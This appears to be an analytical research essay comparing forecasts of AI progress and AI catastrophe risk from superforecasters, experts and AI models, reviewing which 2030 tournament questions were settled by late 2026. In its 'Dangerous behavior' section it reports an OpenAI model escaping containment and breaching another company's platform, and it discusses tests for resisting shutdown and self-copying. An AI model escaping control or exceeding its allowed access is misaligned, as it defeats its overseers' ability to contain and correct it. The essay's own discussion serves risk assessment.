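Suppose two events would each raise a skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If they are independent pieces of evidence, seeing both should raise the estimate to about 9%. If both show the same thing, such as that AI can escape human control, seeing the second should leave the estimate near 1%. A skeptic asked about each event separately would give the same answers in either case.

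The other prediction, that skeptics' answers should rise and fall together, has barely been tested. Rosenberg and colleagues had only begun to look for clusters of people who would respond to the same evidence. Their results don't suggest a single skeptical view. The members of the concerned group who answered all agreed on which way nine of the questions would move them. Skeptics were more divided, and more of them said an event would make no difference. If skeptics all relied on one belief, they should have agreed more about what would count against it, unless the questions missed that belief.

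Their estimates also varied, and at the end of the study the highest was 20,000 times the lowest. With that much variation among eleven people, there may be no single answer for skeptics as a group. One person might rely almost entirely on the belief that AI will remain controllable, while another might have several unrelated doubts.

Researchers could distinguish these people by asking each skeptic to add assumptions one at a time and re-estimate the risk after each. A skeptic might first assume that AI becomes far more capable than humanity by 2060, then that its goals conflict with human survival, then that the first attempts to stop it fail. If the estimate rises sharply after one assumption and hardly changes afterward, that would suggest one central belief, whereas a steady rise would suggest several. The researchers would also have to vary the order, because when steps share a cause,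 whichever assumption comes first accounts for most of the increase.

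## How forecasts and risk estimates have changed since 2023

AI has progressed faster since 2023 than most forecasters expected, and superforecasters, who tend to give low estimates of AI risk, were among the most surprised. Their risk estimates could still be right, because misjudging how soon AI will excel at mathematics doesn't make a forecaster wrong about extinction. But enough has happened to compare forecasters' records on AI progress, and to check whether some of the events that skeptics said in 2023 would or wouldn't change their minds have occurred.

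### Accuracy on AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
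| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. The median superforecaster had expected AI to win gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems got a perfect score a year later. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress on all four measures, but on average the experts had given the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters had.

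Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on other subjects, such as climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

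Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change, and assuming that current trends would continue.

The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the short-run record does not show whose estimates for 2100 to believe.

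The test is also limited because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so they did little to separate good forecasters from ordinary ones. The accuracy scores cover nuclear weapons and carbon capture as well as AI, so they can't show whether the people who best anticipated AI progress were more worried about AI. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

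#### Todd's review of recent forecasts

More recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that someone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

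These are some of the forecasts, all for the end of 2026:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by METR | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
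| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most people on the first two measures, but his forecasts were still far too low. Even in the *AI 2027* scenario, the largest AI company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. According to Todd, events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario.

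The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of the standard of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward, in about 2054. The median expert on the institute's panel was more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the best human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that it would happen that year. That September, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, about the equations of fluid flow.

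Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd and others guessed halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. They also read benchmark scores too literally. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

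The misses are less damning than their number suggests, because they aren't independent. Anyone who assumed the slower trend would have underestimated mathematics, programming and revenue together. Todd also had a stake in the result, having argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might well arrive by 2030. Alexander reports that some experts don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found an error in the other direction. Forecasters as a group had been too optimistic about at least one benchmark, on which scores stopped at around 80%.

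Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. This fits the 2023 skeptics' view that the world would be slow to adopt new technology, even though superforecasters underestimated the technology itself.

### The 2030 questions as of December 2026

Most of the 2023 study's questions stay open until 2030, but the answers to some are already clear. The table shows the current status of ten questions, the median probability that skeptics gave each event in 2023, and the median probability of existential catastrophe that they said they would give if the event happened and if it didn't.

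| Event by 2030 | State in December 2026 | Skeptics' chance in 2023 | Risk estimate if it happens | Risk estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Apparently met | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | Close | 19% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | Open | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
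| The US requires testing of AI before deployment | Not met | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Corporate AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | No sign of it | 5% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| US economic growth averages 4% a year | Off course | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | Partly met | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| METR or a similar project finds that AI can acquire resources, avoid shutdown and make effective plans to copy itself | Open | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
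| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | Open | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | Survey due in 2030 | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |

Skeptics said in 2023 that the events that have since happened, or nearly happened, would matter little to them. The three events that would have raised their median estimate to 1% or more are all unsettled. A skeptic could therefore have been badly surprised by AI's progress since 2023 and still, judging by their answers then, have little reason to become more worried. If the result in mathematics and an AI victory over superforecasters were independent pieces of evidence, so that their effects multiplied, a skeptic with the median responses would go from 0.10% to about 0.24%.

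#### Abilities

The mathematics question listed the Collatz conjecture, David Hilbert's unsolved problems from 1900, and the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. AI counted as responsible if a panel from Open Philanthropy judged that people had found the key pieces of a solution by prompting an AI system. OpenAI's solution to the fluid-flow problem appears to meet these terms, although the panel would make the final decision.

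If the solution counts, it may be stronger evidence than participants had in mind. A forecaster in 2023 could reasonably have imagined one theorem, found by a system that was good at little else. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems. The question would resolve the same way for one solution or several hundred, so the skeptics' 0.12% is a poor guide to how they should respond to what happened.

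The 2023 question on forecasting was whether an AI could beat the median forecast of ten superforecasters in a 2030 contest of 100 questions, half of them with long series of past data and half without. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) notes that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's test, ForecastBench, in July 2026. A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville thought language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now finds AI agents increasingly hard for skilled people to beat. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but the public rankings support this view. In August, AI agents held half of the top ten places in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. AI would still have to go from matching superforecasters to beating them, and it has more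 than three years left to improve.

The coding question is harder to settle because the usual measures don't test whether AI can reliably write code without bugs. METR's three-hour figure is for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and a system that fails one time in five isn't reliable, however long the task. The skeptics' median estimate would be 0.12% whichever way this question resolves.

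#### Policy and the economy

The question about testing was whether the US government would implement "regulation requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed". The government has become much more involved in AI but has not required such testing. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that a June executive order had called for companies to voluntarily give the government early access to leading models. On June 12 the government also used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic had already released them. The directive therefore also did not count for a newer question about whether governments would restrict a model's first release, which the institute had put to its panel only days before. Experts and superforecasters both gave such a restriction a 50% chance by 2030.

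A drop in AI investment of at least three-quarters from its 2021 level would have reassured skeptics more than anything else in the table. Companies seem very unlikely to cut back that far while the two leading developers' sales exceed $100 billion a year.

The US economy grew 2.4% in 2025. If it averaged that rate from 2024 through 2026, it would need to grow about 5.2% a year from 2027 through 2030 to average 4% over the seven years.

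#### Dangerous behavior

AI systems have now met the first of two conditions in the question about disabling an AI after it seeks power. Behaviors that counted as seeking power included hacking without instructions and getting around developers' attempts to limit the system. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached another company's platform in July 2026.

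The second part is whether the developer then tried to "disable or destroy" a system that had cost at least $10 million to develop. It is unclear whether stopping one run of a model, or adding safeguards before using it again, would count. People who disagree about AI risk will probably disagree about this too, and the 2023 researchers worried about this problem with wording. Even a clear yes would raise the median skeptic's estimate only to 0.20%.

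The METR question is the most important one to follow because it was expected to narrow the disagreement most. A positive finding requires much more than an escape. The models must make workable plans to copy themselves, and they must be able to get resources and resist shutdown outside a controlled environment. The evidence must come from the real world or from tests that closely resemble it. A model that breaks into a computer system hasn't shown that it could survive there while people tried to remove it. Still, the skeptics' estimate of a 1% chance of a positive finding by the end of 2030 looks too low now that models have escaped containment without anyone intending it.

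Nothing comparable to the pair of disasters seems to have happened. When the institute surveyed its panel in May and June 2026, it treated an AI event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage as not yet having happened. An expensive accident that kills no one is still the easiest way to meet the 2023 question's terms.

### Estimates of catastrophe in 2026

The most useful recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel survey that defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

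The institute also asked the panel to assume particular rates of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table sets the answers beside those from the 2022 tournament, which used almost the same definition:

| Median chance of AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
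|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Meanwhile, people have come to expect AI to arrive much sooner. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Yet the 2026 risk estimates for 2050 and 2100 are less than half those from 2022, the opposite of what we would expect if shorter timelines raised them.

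The difference between 12% and 5% could come entirely from who answered, so it does not show that experts have become less worried. The tournament's AI experts were about 30 volunteers who had stayed through months of argument about existential risk, whereas the institute did not choose LEAP's experts for their interest in the subject.

The 2030 figures may even show a rise in estimated risk per year. In 2022, experts gave a probability of 0.35% for a period of a little over eight years. In 2026, a less worried sample gave nearly the same probability for about four and a half years. That is roughly 50% more risk per year, though the difference may mean nothing with estimates this small.

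The answers about slow and rapid progress are better evidence, since the same experts gave both. Their median estimate is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030, so these experts do think pace matters. In their written reasons, even the optimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

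If a LEAP expert with the median answers became certain of rapid AI progress, their estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe this century would rise only from 5% to 10%. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts' estimates of the same outcome were nearly six times as high as superforecasters'. Among LEAP's experts, at least, even a dramatic change in timelines should therefore change risk estimates by less than the gap between those two groups.

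#### Superforecasters on smaller harms

The institute's summary of the survey reports median forecasts of AI-related catastrophe only for experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters have changed their 2022 estimates. It also reports forecasts of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%.

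Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about harm on this scale. Both groups thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Forecasters can give low estimates of extinction without believing that AI is safe. They might expect accidents to be limited or to prompt people to act. Some panelists argued that early disasters would lead to protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

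#### Figures that can't be compared

Another 2026 survey, by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, seems far more alarming. The researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to Axios, they found a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause harm that could kill millions. That is almost 70 times LEAP's estimate of 0.3% by 2030.

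Most of this difference probably comes from the definitions. The University of Queensland (2026) says an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. LEAP's threshold is more than 800 million deaths. A single cyberattack that caused more than $100 billion in losses would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second. The experts who used the broader definition were also asked to assume that nobody acted to reduce the risks. Under that assumption, they thought 18 of the 24 risks were more than 10% likely to become catastrophic.

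The central figure in the 2023 study, the skeptics' 0.12%, was for extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. Comparing it with LEAP's 5% would wrongly suggest that experts are now forty times as worried as the skeptics were, because the same skeptics gave a higher estimate, 1%, for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. Statements by individuals are even less useful for detecting a trend. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%, but that may always have been Hubinger's view.

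### Stated and actual changes of mind

A forecaster's prediction of how an event would change their mind is useful only if it is accurate. The 2023 project gave some reason to doubt such predictions, because policy news changed the minds of three members of the concerned group more than predictions of this kind had suggested. A later study of biological risk came close to a proper test of whether forecasters respond to events as they predict.

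In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030.

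SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, was already testing models, and its results in April 2025 showed that OpenAI's o3 had reached the level in question. Experts whose earlier answers reflected their real views should then have multiplied their estimates by about five, even without an epidemic or other sign of harm.

Experts can have good reasons not to change their minds when AI achieves a result earlier than they expected. Someone who expected the result in the 2030s may have pictured a world in which AI had also changed laboratories, medicine and much else. If the result arrives years early and little else has changed, they could reasonably conclude that the test was easier than it looked and that passing it means less. But someone who simply doesn't want to change their mind could give the same explanation, and it is hard for an outsider to tell the difference. Researchers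 would have to ask the same experts again to find out whether they changed their views.

Skeptics face a similar choice over mathematics, but they had said they would change their estimates very little. Asking the 2023 participants how much the past year's mathematical results have changed their estimates would directly test the updates they predicted. If skeptics were much more worried, that would suggest the value of information calculated in 2023 was too low. If they were no more worried, they would have predicted their own reactions well, but those reactions could still be wrong.

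### AI models as risk forecasters

Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has also been collecting risk estimates from AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) asks four leading models every week for the probability of various disasters and takes the median. Each model does its own research online, then submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. A human panel could not keep up this weekly schedule for long.

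At launch, the models' median for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The two later figures are more than double those of LEAP's experts. The models' estimates for 2050 varied widely, from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). By the time Harford wrote about the project, in a column published in October, the median for 2050 had fallen below 5%. A drop of more than a percentage point within weeks probably reflects noise in the method more than any evidence that the risk has fallen.

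AIRO also measures how risk estimates depend on AI progress. Each model first forecasts the top score six months ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. It then forecasts the risks again, assuming progress is faster or slower than its median forecast. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their estimates of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. This is much less than the twelvefold difference between LEAP's two scenarios, but those scenarios are also much further apart. They range from a helpful assistant to a machine that outperforms the best humans, while AIRO compares median progress over six months with somewhat faster progress.

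AI now forecasts ordinary events about as well as the best people, which is the case for taking AIRO's numbers seriously. But AIRO's forecasts are different, because many concern events decades away, which nobody has a track record of forecasting, and some are conditional. Alexander talked to people at the institute and writes that when it tested AI on conditional questions about a year ago, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones and did not seem to fully understand the idea of a conditional. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought the models were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess how they compared with an average intelligent person.

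AI forecasters also share the human weakness that matters most here. Like people, they gave a 5% chance of a Millennium Prize solution in 2026. AIRO's models also search the web for evidence, and their searches have probably returned the published estimates of experts and superforecasters. Agreement between the models and either group would therefore not be independent support for that group's estimates.

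Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the two conditions comes true. The institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play it forward many times, then compare what happens under both conditions with what the AI forecast. If the models are much worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones even in a game, which is much simpler than the world, AIRO's estimates of how progress affects risk will deserve less trust than its ordinary forecasts.
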